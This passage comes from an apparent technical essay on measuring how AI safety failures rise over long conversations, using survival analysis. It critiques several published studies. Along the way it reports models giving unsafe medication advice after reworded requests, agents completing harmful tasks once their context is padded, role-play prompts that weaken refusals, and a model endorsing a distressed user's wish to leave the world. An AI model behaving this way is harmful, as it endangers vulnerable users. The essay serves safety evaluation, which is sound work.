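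If the rates at eight checkpoints are independent, the chance that each is lower than the one before is 1 in 40,320. In the extreme case where each rate is the previous one plus a random step, equally likely to be up or down, an unbroken fall needs seven downward steps in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 128, which is 315 times as high, even with no aging. Real conversations probably lie somewhere between these two cases. If the correlation only tripled the variance of S, the Z score in the example would shrink to −1.64, and a result that extreme would turn up by chance about 10% of the time.

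Statistical corrections for correlated data exist, but eight checkpoints are too few to estimate the correlation well. Taking more checkpoints from the same conversation adds little information, since neighbouring ones share nearly all their text. It's better to run more conversations and treat each as a single observation. A tester with 30 independent conversations could calculate Sen's slope for each one and count how many slopes are negative. If upward and downward drifts were equally likely, about 15 would be negative, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur less than 2% of the time. The tester should then do the same with the fresh-start controls, whose slopes should be close to zero. If the controls' scores also fall, the model or the judge changed during the test.

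## Estimating the failure rate turn by turn

To estimate the hazard, a researcher needs to know the turn at which each conversation first failed. A safe-response rate doesn't show this, but if a test recorded every reply, the researcher can find it by simply rearranging the logs.

### From conversation logs to a survival curve

The researcher makes one row for every turn of every conversation and enters a 1 if the reply was a safety failure or a 0 if it wasn't. A conversation's rows stop at its first failure, or at its last turn if it never fails. A conversation that fails at turn 3 therefore has three rows (0, 0, 1), and one that ends safely after five turns has five zeros. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard and its estimate are

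h(t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t) ≈ d(t) / n(t)

where n(t) is the number of conversations that reach turn t without an earlier failure and d(t) is the number that fail there. The estimate is just the average of the ones and zeros in the rows for turn t.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, published enough detail to estimate the failure rate at each turn from real safety data. Their benchmark has 500 scripted conversations in which a user with a serious medical problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it alone and asks for medication advice. The user then rewords the request in two follow-up messages, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe. They ran every script on eight models, which gave 4,000 conversations. An automatic judge labelled each reply safe, leaky (partial information) or unsafe. The table counts only unsafe replies as failures,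 and its hazards are calculated from the published counts of every sequence of labels.

| Turn | No earlier failure | First failure at this turn | Hazard | Unsafe share of all replies | Survival after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 73.7% |
| 2 | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% | 53.1% | 28.4% |

At turn 3, 53.1% of all replies were unsafe, but only 225 of those 2,122 unsafe replies came from conversations with no earlier failure. The 53.1% figure is about three times the risk for a conversation that had been safe until then. Counting leaky replies as failures too gives hazards of 27.1%, 62.5% and 21.8%, which follow the same pattern across turns. The true figures are probably a little higher, because two physicians who checked 400 conversations found an unsafe reply in 70.5% of them, while the judge found one in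 66%.

The jump at turn 2 is not evidence of aging, because the user's message changed as well. Among conversations that were safe at turn 1, 79.9% turned unsafe when the second message compared the user with other people, and 21.5% did when it asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy. The wording evidently matters a great deal, and the benchmark has no control that sends the same message in a fresh conversation to separate the effect of the wording from that of the history.

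The survival column is calculated as in the earlier example of 100 invented conversations, and statisticians call the result the Kaplan-Meier curve. The standard error of each estimate is approximately

S(t) × √( sum over turns up to t of d / (n(n − d)) )

For the invented conversations, the estimate of 65.7% after turn 4 has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 82%. Three-quarters of the variance comes from turn 4, when only 20 conversations were left. Survival curves are usually least certain at the right-hand end, where aging should be most visible.

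### Exposure without aging

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.2% per turn. The chance of at least one failure within 100 turns is

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

and within 20 turns it is 3.9%. The first figure is more than four times the second purely because of exposure, meaning the number of chances to fail.

A constant hazard gives conversations a half-life. At a hazard of 0.2% per turn, the half-life is about 346 turns, and a conversation that has already lasted that long has an even chance of lasting another 346. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as the simplest explanation of why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks. Longer tasks have more steps, any of which can end the attempt. Ord measured task length by the time a human would need, and studied task success rather than safety.

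If the hazard is constant, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, whatever the hazard's value, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. The same ratio applies to conversations. If survival falls to 80% at turn 111, a constant hazard would bring it to 50% at about turn 346. If survival reaches 50% by turn 200, the hazard has risen.

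The Weibull distribution turns this comparison into a single number, the shape parameter k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ is the age by which about 63% of conversations have failed. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the age multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so at k = 1.5 it rises by 41%. Two points on a survival curve give a rough estimate of k. If 90% of conversations survive 10 turns and 70% survive 20, then −ln S is 0.105 at the first point and 0.357 at the second. Their ratio, 3.39, must equal 2^k, so k is about 1.76.

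A Weibull hazard can't change direction, however. The TAF-MED hazard rose and then fell, so a single k would describe it badly. The raw hazards are worth plotting before fitting any model.

### When conversations differ from one another

The hazard in pooled data can fall even when no individual conversation gets safer. Suppose half of all conversations are fragile, with a constant hazard of 10% per turn, and half are robust, with a constant hazard of 0.1%. The fragile ones fail early and drop out of the count, so the remaining group is increasingly made up of robust ones. The last column of the table shows the same population with aging added. Each conversation's hazard grows by 3% per turn, which makes it 75% higher at turn 20 than at turn 1.

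| Turn | Fragile share of surviving conversations (no aging) | Pooled hazard (no aging) | Pooled hazard (all conversations aging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.43% |

A tester who stopped at turn 20 would see the hazard fall by about three-quarters in either case. The aging becomes obvious only later, once almost all the fragile conversations have failed.

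TAF-MED has a mixture of this kind. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models, which failed least often, made up 37.5% of the conversations at the start but 61% of those still without a failure at turn 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 12.5% to 3%. If each model counts equally at every turn, the three hazards become 26.4%, 55.5% and 26.4%, so the apparent improvement between turns 1 and 3 in the pooled figures comes from the changing mix of models. The hazards of individual models did change, with Grok's falling from 14.8% to 3.6% and Gemini's rising from 25.8% to 65.9%.

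Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a declining hazard in a pooled curve doesn't show that the hazard declines within each task. Ord had dropped the constant hazard and concluded that the hazard declines during a task, after other researchers fitted Weibull curves to agents' success rates and found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. But if tasks differ in difficulty, and difficulty multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, a pooled curve with shape 0.6 can arise from individual curves with any shape of 0.6 or more, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

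A mixture of constant hazards always gives a falling pooled hazard, so mixing can hide aging. A rising pooled hazard is therefore fairly good evidence that something changes within conversations, even if it is the user's behaviour.

Logs from real users are an exception, because users decide when to leave. Suppose 900 routine conversations have a constant hazard of 0.1% per turn and 100 conversations with distressed users have a constant hazard of 2%. The pooled hazard at turn 1 is 0.29%. If 10 of the routine conversations and 50 of the distressed ones are still going at turn 100, the pooled hazard is about 1.7%, nearly six times as high, even though no conversation has aged. I expect this effect to be common, since people in trouble may well talk for longer.

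### Running the same conversation several times

Repeated runs of the same scripted conversation can separate aging from mixing. If the hazard is constant, the chance of surviving 20 turns is the square of the chance of surviving 10. If the hazard rises, the chance of surviving 20 is lower than that square. For a mixed set of scripts, the tester has to square each script's 10-turn survival chance before averaging.

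In the half-and-half example without aging, 66.9% of conversations survive 10 turns and 55.1% survive 20. If the pooled hazard were constant, only 44.8% (the square of 66.9%) would survive 20 turns, so the hazard appears to fall. The mix of fragile and robust conversations explains the difference. Fragile ones have a 34.9% chance of surviving 10 turns and robust ones 99.0%, and the average of the squares of those chances is 55.1%, which matches survival at turn 20. With aging added, survival at turn 20 is 51.4%, but the average of the squares is 53.2%. The tester needs many runs to detect this gap of about two points, which is the sign of aging.

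If a tester runs a script n times and K runs survive to turn t, then K(K − 1) / (n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of the square of the script's probability of surviving to that turn. It is the share of pairs of runs in which both survived. Zhao showed that this test requires only that the runs of a script be independent of each other.

Zhao tested two open models on long chains of simple arithmetic. If the failure rate stayed constant within each chain, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the average, across chains, of the squared chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's chance was about 50 to 63 percentage points below that, and gpt-oss-20b's was 13 points below the equivalent figure for chains twice as long. Failures therefore accumulated faster in the second half of at least some chains.

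The experiments also revealed a problem with comparing tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The longer task was harder from the beginning, mainly because it came with longer lists of numbers to look things up in. In a test that recorded only final success, this extra difficulty would have looked like a rising hazard.

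Ordinary conversations mostly avoid this problem, because the user's messages arrive one at a time and the model can't see how many will follow. The problem returns when a benchmark gives one result per dialogue and sorts the dialogues by length. *SaFeR-Steer* reports such results on SafeMT, another benchmark for models that read images. Before safety training, attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 26% of two-turn dialogues, 42% of four-turn ones and 34% of eight-turn ones. After training, the rates were 6%, 17% and 21%. The benefit of training seems to shrink as dialogues get longer, but the longer dialogues may contain harder attacks.

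### Explaining the hazard with regression

Researchers usually want to know what raises the hazard as well as whether it rises. The Cox model gives every conversation the same baseline hazard h₀(t) and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the conversation's features x:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·x)

If β is 0.7 for some feature, each extra unit of that feature about doubles the hazard, whether at turn 5 or turn 50. Aging would appear as a rise in the baseline hazard, h₀(t), over the conversation. Papers that use Cox models often report only the multiplying factors, called hazard ratios, which don't show whether the baseline rises.

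An accelerated failure time model stretches or compresses time instead:

ln T = θ·z + σε

Here z holds the features, ε is random variation and σ scales it. A feature with an acceleration factor of 0.5 halves the time to failure, so a median of 60 turns becomes 30. If T follows a Weibull distribution, the shape k is 1/σ, so fitting the model estimates aging together with the effects of the features.

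Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, fitted both kinds of model to conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer. They measured factual consistency, not safety. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 700 questions on 39 subjects. When the first answer was right, up to eight follow-ups challenged it, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim of expertise or a specific wrong answer. The event being modeled was the first incorrect answer. The dataset had 36,951 turns.

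Li and colleagues compared the models on a held-out fifth of the conversations. The concordance index is the share of pairs of conversations for which a model correctly predicts which one fails first, and random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Model | Concordance index | Brier score, averaged over eight rounds |
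|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with drift effects that vary by model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| The same, with drift effects that vary by model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Li and colleagues concluded that accelerated failure time models are clearly better than Cox models. But the two rank conversations almost equally well, and the Brier scores look wrong. Predicting a 50% chance for every conversation would score 0.25, yet the Cox models scored a worse 0.45 or so in the last two rounds. A log-normal accelerated model scored 0.000 at round 8, which would require an almost certain and correct prediction for every test conversation, even though 52 of the 140 never failed. It seems much more likely that the scoring mishandled censored conversations than that the predictions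 were so accurate. I wouldn't choose between the two kinds of model on this evidence.

They also described the risk as accelerating, partly because the effect of drift changed from round to round, but that concerns the features, not the baseline. The timing of the failures is better evidence. The 88 test conversations that failed did so at round 5.7 on average. With a constant hazard and the same share of conversations surviving eight rounds, the average would be about 3.9, so the hazard probably rose. This is only a hint, because the test set is oddly small. The 36,951 turns imply more than 4,100 conversations, so a test set of one fifth should contain over 800. The user also challenged the answer in every round, so the effects of the conversation's age and of accumulated pressure can't be separated.

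### Does drift protect a conversation?

The best-known finding of Li and colleagues is that an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next sharply raised the risk of failure. They measured this drift by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between lists. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7, and they estimated with an accelerated failure time model that an abrupt change cut the expected time to failure to about 15% of what it would otherwise be.

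They took this to mean that abrupt shifts in meaning are dangerous, but every follow-up in these conversations is about the original question and uses one of eight templates. A large distance may just reflect a switch to a more persuasive kind of challenge, such as from "Are you sure?" to naming a wrong answer. They didn't include the template as a variable in their models, so they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

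Cumulative drift, the total of these distances so far, appeared to be protective. It lowered the hazard in the Cox models and lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 in the accelerated failure time models. Li and colleagues suggested that language models adapt to a conversation as it drifts.

A simpler explanation is that a total of distances can only grow, so conversations that last longer accumulate more drift by construction. Suppose each new message adds 0.5. A conversation that fails at round 3 has a total of 1.0, and one that lasts eight rounds has 3.5. Drift would look strongly protective in a regression of survival time on the total, even if it had no effect. The accelerated models are open to this error because their features summarise whole conversations, and the error occurs if the totals stop at the first failure. Li and colleagues treated the agreement between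 the two kinds of model as proof that the effect is real, but the accelerated model is the less reliable of the two here.

The Cox model compares conversations at the same round, which removes this problem but not the effect of selection. For example, suppose an abrupt change raises the hazard for one turn from 1% to 5% in 100 firm conversations and from 10% to 50% in 100 fragile ones. After that turn, 95 firm and 50 fragile conversations remain, with a hazard of 4.1% on the next calm turn. Without the change, 99 firm and 90 fragile ones would remain, with a hazard of 5.3%. The group with more drift looks safer afterwards because the change has already removed many of its fragile conversations.

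Li and colleagues' own risk groups also cast doubt on the protective effect of cumulative drift. They described the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and its median time to failure was 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. Both results could be true, since conversations with a large total have usually had large jumps and the regressions attribute the harm to the jumps. But even then, an operator who saw a lot of drift should still worry. A fairer test would measure drift over only the first three rounds, then compare later failures among repeated runs of the same question. Until someone does this, I don't think the protective effect is a sound basis for leaving a long conversation alone, or for the alert system they built on their model.

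### Different shapes in different agents

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used a larger data set and a longer horizon. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose to wait or eat, and eating ended the run. They measured broken commitments to wait, which have little to do with safety, but the 84,540 runs show how much the shape of a hazard can vary.

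Pooled over eight models, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step, and the hazard afterwards averaged about 0.7% per step. This pooled pattern looks like the opposite of aging, but the curves differ between models. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had an early peak and then a second rise between steps 14 and 19. A reset at step 12 might have helped these last two and done nothing for the others, which the pooled curve could not have shown.

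The late rise is still weak evidence of aging through accumulated text. The prompt at every step included how many of the 20 minutes had passed, and the agent may have reacted to the stated time. A control could test this by starting a new conversation with a prompt that gives the time as minute 17.

Bogdanov and colleagues also recorded a case of survivor selection. Some agents could see how many of their peers had eaten so far, a number that can only go up for any one agent. The average among agents still waiting sometimes went down, because those who had seen many peers eat were more likely to eat and leave the group. Average cumulative drift could similarly fall among conversations that have not yet failed.

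The survival curves in *SaFeR-Steer* do concern safety. A judge scored each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at its first score below 2. The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0, so this cut-off counts bare refusals as failures, along with harmful help. The table gives the estimated share of conversations that survive ten turns at each cut-off.

| Failure means a score below | Base model | After safety training |
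|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmful replies only) | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 (the main analysis) | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

Training helped at every cut-off, and the one in the first row is closest to a safety failure as defined here. Training raised survival after ten turns from 9% to 80%, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold drop in the average hazard per turn, from about 21% to about 2.2%.

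Whether the training slowed aging is harder to determine. The researchers say failures shifted to later turns, but a lower constant hazard would also delay failures, even with no aging. At a constant 21% per turn, half of all conversations would fail by about turn 3, and at 2.2%, by about turn 31. The benchmark also starts with harmless turns and introduces risk later, so even a rising hazard would partly reflect that order.

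### Rare failures and repeated samples

Hazards of several per cent are easy to measure, but a well-trained agent in ordinary use should fail far less often. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that the hazard at turn 100 is below 1 in 10,000. If the hazard were exactly that high, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations would be 0.9999^n. This drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

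So the company needs about 30,000 conversations that reach turn 100 without failing, and none of them can fail at that turn. If one does, the company needs about 47,000. If only one conversation in 50 gets that far, the company has to collect 1.5 million to get 30,000 that do.

If the company assumes that the hazard is roughly constant between turns 91 and 110, it needs only about 1,500 conversations, because each contributes 20 turns. However, it then learns nothing about changes within that range. Difficult test requests help more, because they make failures more common. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hazard from 0.2% to 0.4%, the company needs about 11,700 conversations at each age, compared with about 430 for a rise from 5% to 10%.

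Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, dealt with rare failures in a different setting. They defined time-to-unsafe-sampling as the number of responses a model must generate to one prompt before an unsafe one appears. If the responses are independent and each has probability p of being unsafe, then

P(T = j) = p(1 − p)^(j−1)

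and the average wait is 1/p. The name suggests aging, but nothing ages here. The hundredth response comes from the same context as the first, so the hazard is constant by construction. At turn 100 of a conversation, by contrast, the model reads 99 earlier exchanges. A prompt that yields an unsafe response once in 500 samples reveals how risky that prompt is and nothing about turn 500. Davidov and colleagues also allow for responses that depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker revises the prompt after each attempt, and there the hazard could change.

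Rare failures cause heavy censoring. If p is one in a million and the budget is ten samples, the tester will almost never see a failure. Davidov and colleagues therefore predict a lower bound that the true wait should meet or exceed for, say, 90% of new prompts. If p were known to be 0.001, the bound would be 106 samples. They fix each prompt's budget before sampling starts so that censoring can't depend on the results, which nobody can do with real users.

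Repeated sampling could still be useful in an aging test. A tester could save conversations that have had no failure by turn 100, sample many replies from each at that point, and compare the failure rate with the rate at turn 1. If a typical conversation produced an unsafe reply once in every 1,000 samples at turn 1 and once in every 200 at turn 100, its risk per reply would have risen fivefold. I know of no study that has tried this. Estimating the hazard this way would take far fewer long conversations than sampling one reply from each, though the tester would still need enough different conversations to represent the ones that users have.

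## Finding what in the history changes the behaviour

When an agent starts failing more often late in a saved conversation, a tester can look for the cause. The whole history is text, so the tester can edit it, send the same request again and see whether the failures stop.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an agent gives unsafe replies to a certain request 30% of the time at turn 60. The tester makes four edited versions of the context, all with the same opening developer instructions and final message, and samples 200 replies from each. The results might look like this.

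| What comes before the reply | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| The full history | 30% |
| The last message in a fresh context | 4% |
| Neutral conversation of equal length, then the last message | 7% |
| The same history, with refusals in place of the agent's earlier concessions | 10% |
| The full history, with the original rules restated before the last message | 18% |

The agent fails on the last message 30% of the time with the conversation history but only 4% of the time in a fresh context, so the history accounts for the other 26 points. If it also failed 30% of the time in a fresh context, the cause would be the message itself rather than aging.

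Neutral text of equal length brings the rate to 7%, so length alone explains little of the rise. A rate near 30% would mean that any long conversation is risky, whatever its topic, and that shortening the context should help.

Replacing the concessions removes 20 points. In this example, the agent's own bad replies cause most of the degradation, so removing or correcting them should help more than shortening the conversation. If the edit had made no difference, the tester could stop investigating precedents.

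Restating the rules lowers the rate by 12 percentage points. The agent evidently still responds to the rules when they are recent, but they don't fully offset the effect of the rest of the history. This test matters most for forgotten restrictions, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. A drop to 4% would have pointed to a simple remedy.

The three effects overlap, so they add up to 35 points even though there are only 26 to explain. A reminder may work partly by counteracting the earlier concessions. The tester can check this by removing the concessions and adding the reminder in the same version. If that version fails 9% of the time, the reminder adds almost nothing once the concessions are gone.

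If none of the edits helps much, the cause is probably something the user said, such as a false claim to be a doctor. The tester can then delete half of the turns, see whether the failures persist, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. Six rounds are enough to search 60 turns if a single turn is responsible.

Each edit can also give misleading results. A run of inserted refusals sets a precedent too, which could push the failure rate below that of a fresh start. The user's next message may also make no sense after a refusal ("thanks, that worked"). It's therefore worth also running a version that replaces the concessions with harmless answers. Neutral text should have the same alternating turns as the original, because a single block from a novel would change the format as well as the content. A reminder adds text just before the request, so it needs a control with an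 equally long passage about something else.

With 200 replies per version, the standard error is about 3 points for a rate of 30% and 1.4 points for a rate of 4%. The effect of the concessions is clear, but the gap between 4% and 7% could be due to chance. The tester must also repeat the procedure on many conversations, because testing one saved context can identify the cause only in that context.

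### Length on its own

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) ran the neutral-text test on agents that use tools. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it, with simulated tools and a harmless version of each task. The researchers padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens. One automatic judge labelled refusals, and a separate score measured how much of the task the agent completed. The table shows results for random tokens placed after the task.

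| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fairly steady, then a jump near the model's limit of 128,000 tokens | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high and steady, with at most 150,000 tokens | Tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

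Hadeliya and colleagues give two figures for Grok, both of which show a large fall. The figure in the abstract is about 10%, but in the results they write that the rate became "half as high", which would be about 40%.

As inputs grew longer, some models refused more often and others less. The direction can even reverse within one model, as it did in GPT-4.1-nano, which refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. None of these is a leading model now, and newer ones may well handle long inputs better, but a developer can't assume that one model will change in the same way as another.

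Refusals can increase without a model becoming safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model given 200,000 random tokens may respond that it can't help because it can no longer identify the task, and a judge may count that as a refusal.

The same problem affects the harm score. An agent that can no longer use its tools in the right order will fail at fraud as surely as it fails at booking a flight, and its harm score will improve. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Together these would reduce the harm score to

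0.5 × (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 0.32

of its starting value, which is close to what happened. On this rough calculation, lost competence contributed more to the fall than refusals did. The true split is uncertain because agents can refuse harmless tasks too, and can earn partial credit before refusing.

Grok 4 Fast is the more worrying case. With a long context, it refused far less often, but it also became unable to do the harmless tasks, so its harm score fell sharply. A tester who looked only at harm would conclude that the long context had made Grok safer. A later version that could still do the tasks at 200,000 tokens and refused as rarely would be much more dangerous. A test of how context length affects safety therefore needs harmless tasks of the same difficulty, to show whether the agent could have done the harmful ones.

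The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was passages of fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on related subjects, random tokens and lists of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok kept their competence longer when the padding came before the task. That order is closer to a conversation, where the new request comes after the history. The refusal rates in the table were measured with the request first and a long stretch of random text after it. They show that length can disturb refusal, but they are a poor estimate of how much an ordinary long conversation would disturb it.

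### Drifting away from the Assistant

The topic of a conversation may matter more than its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to study this. They started from the idea that a language model can play many characters and that training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. If a model shifts to another character during a conversation, its safety behaviour may weaken.

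They measured this through the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester, and wrote five prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations of the rest to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, and then calculated

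Assistant Axis = average for ordinary answers − average of the role vectors

A reply's projection onto the axis measures how far its activations point in that direction. High values mean that the model is behaving like its usual self. Lu and colleagues found support for this choice of axis, because in all three models it nearly matched the direction along which the role vectors varied most.

To see how the position changes, they had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each combination of topic, tested model and simulated user. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing, but moved far from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

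This looks like aging, but it could be a response to what users were saying at the time. Lu and colleagues took about 15,000 user messages for each model, converted each into numbers that represent its meaning, and used them to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. They concluded that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

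This counts against accumulation. If each message gave the model a small push and the pushes added up, the latest message should predict the change in position better than the position itself, but it predicted the position better. The 10% is also roughly what we would expect if the position depended only on the latest message. The change would then depend on the previous message as well, and neighbouring messages tend to be alike. If their effects had a correlation of 0.5, the latest message would explain about 9 to 16% of the change.

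The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The messages came from four very different subjects, so a regression could predict position quite well just by separating therapy messages from coding messages, even if the model drifted gradually within each therapy conversation. Lu and colleagues also didn't put the previous position and the latest message into the same regression, which would have compared them directly. And, as they acknowledge, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. The same-message test would settle much of this. If the message from turn 15 of a therapy conversation puts a fresh model at the same point on the axis, the earlier 14 turns didn't affect the model's position.

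One of their case studies suggests that both matter. A user first told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's position moved far from the Assistant end of the axis. It returned to the normal range after the user asked for some ordinary explanations. This isn't much like software aging, because a leaking server doesn't recover when its users send easier requests. But when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. Without a role-play prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to comparable questions at most 4.5% of the time. The old instruction was still in the context and apparently had an effect, even though Qwen's position on the axis looked normal.

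Position therefore predicts harm imperfectly. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role on the first turn and asked a harmful question on the second. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, while distant ones sometimes did. Roles at a similar distance can also differ in how harmful they are, as with an angel and a demon, which are about equally far from the Assistant.

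### Holding the model in place

If drift along the axis causes harmful replies, preventing the drift should prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move away from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activation h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and τ is the lowest projection they allow. Suppose v has length one and τ is 10. An activation with a projection of 14 stays as it is. One with a projection of 6 is 4 short, so the formula adds 4v and brings it up to 10. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, about where the average ordinary answer lies, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

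Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reported a reduction of roughly 50% in its announcement. Both figures are for prompts with instructions to play a harmful character. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without capping, so after a 60% cut they would still succeed about 26 to 35% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings partly based on these results, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

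For long conversations, the evidence comes from a handful of replays. In one case, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama, and the model's position slowly fell until Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages again with capping on, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested that the user also seek out other people.

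The replays are a good diagnostic because only the activations differ at first, though the histories diverge as the capped model gives different replies. Capping the activations only during the final reply, after the original history, would show whether the model's position at that moment causes the failure. These tests require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run them on a commercial model.

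### Does drift level off?

Even if a conversation does pull a model away from its instructions, the pull may not keep getting stronger. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift soon settles at a stable level. They measured drift by comparing a model with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn t, they calculated

D(t) = sum over possible next tokens of q × ln(q / p)

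where q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is GPT-4.1's. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. They described its course with a recurrence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift, η is random variation of at most ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence will settle around the level where g is zero.

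They tested this in two settings. In the first, a model rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user increasingly pushed for something more casual. In the second, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline in a benchmark called τ-bench, so the drift was a simulated user losing track of its goal, not an assistant losing its safety behaviour.

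Divergence fluctuated in both settings but didn't keep growing. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations slightly lowered the average divergence and improved the scores that another language model gave for alignment with the goal.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without and with reminders | Alignment score out of 5, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
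| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The size of the reminders' effect is uncertain. The table shows a 7% drop in divergence for the smaller Llama model, but elsewhere Dongre and colleagues give figures that imply a 31% drop. In some cases the drift resumed a few turns after the reminder, but alignment scores improved for all three models, which makes reminders worth trying. The reminders restated a customer's goal, so their effect on refusals is unknown.

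The claim that drift levels off is weaker. Eight turns are too few to show what happens over 200. Using GPT-4.1 as the reference could also hide a decline, because it receives the same history. If that history made both models drift in the same way, the divergence between them would stay flat.

To show that something pulls the divergence back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

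D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

Pure noise also gives the negative slope b that they read as a restoring force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw with variance σ². A high value is usually followed by a lower one because high values are unusual. The covariance between the change and the current value is −σ², so the slope is −σ² / σ² = −1. The change has variance 2σ², and the current value accounts for half of it, so R², the share of variation that the line explains, is 0.5.

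For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the estimated slope was −1.05 and the R² was 0.49, almost exactly what independent noise would give. Four of the six slopes were between −0.95 and −1.25. These results are compatible with a stable average, but they don't show that a model that had really drifted would come back, because even a random walk, which has no restoring force, tends to produce a negative slope in a series of eight points.

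One of the other slopes, −2.44 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, contradicts the theory. It means that each deviation from the stable level is multiplied by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44 at the next turn. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.44, then 2.07, then −2.99, so the fitted model swings further from its supposed equilibrium each turn. The real divergence probably didn't do this, and seven changes were too few for a reliable estimate.

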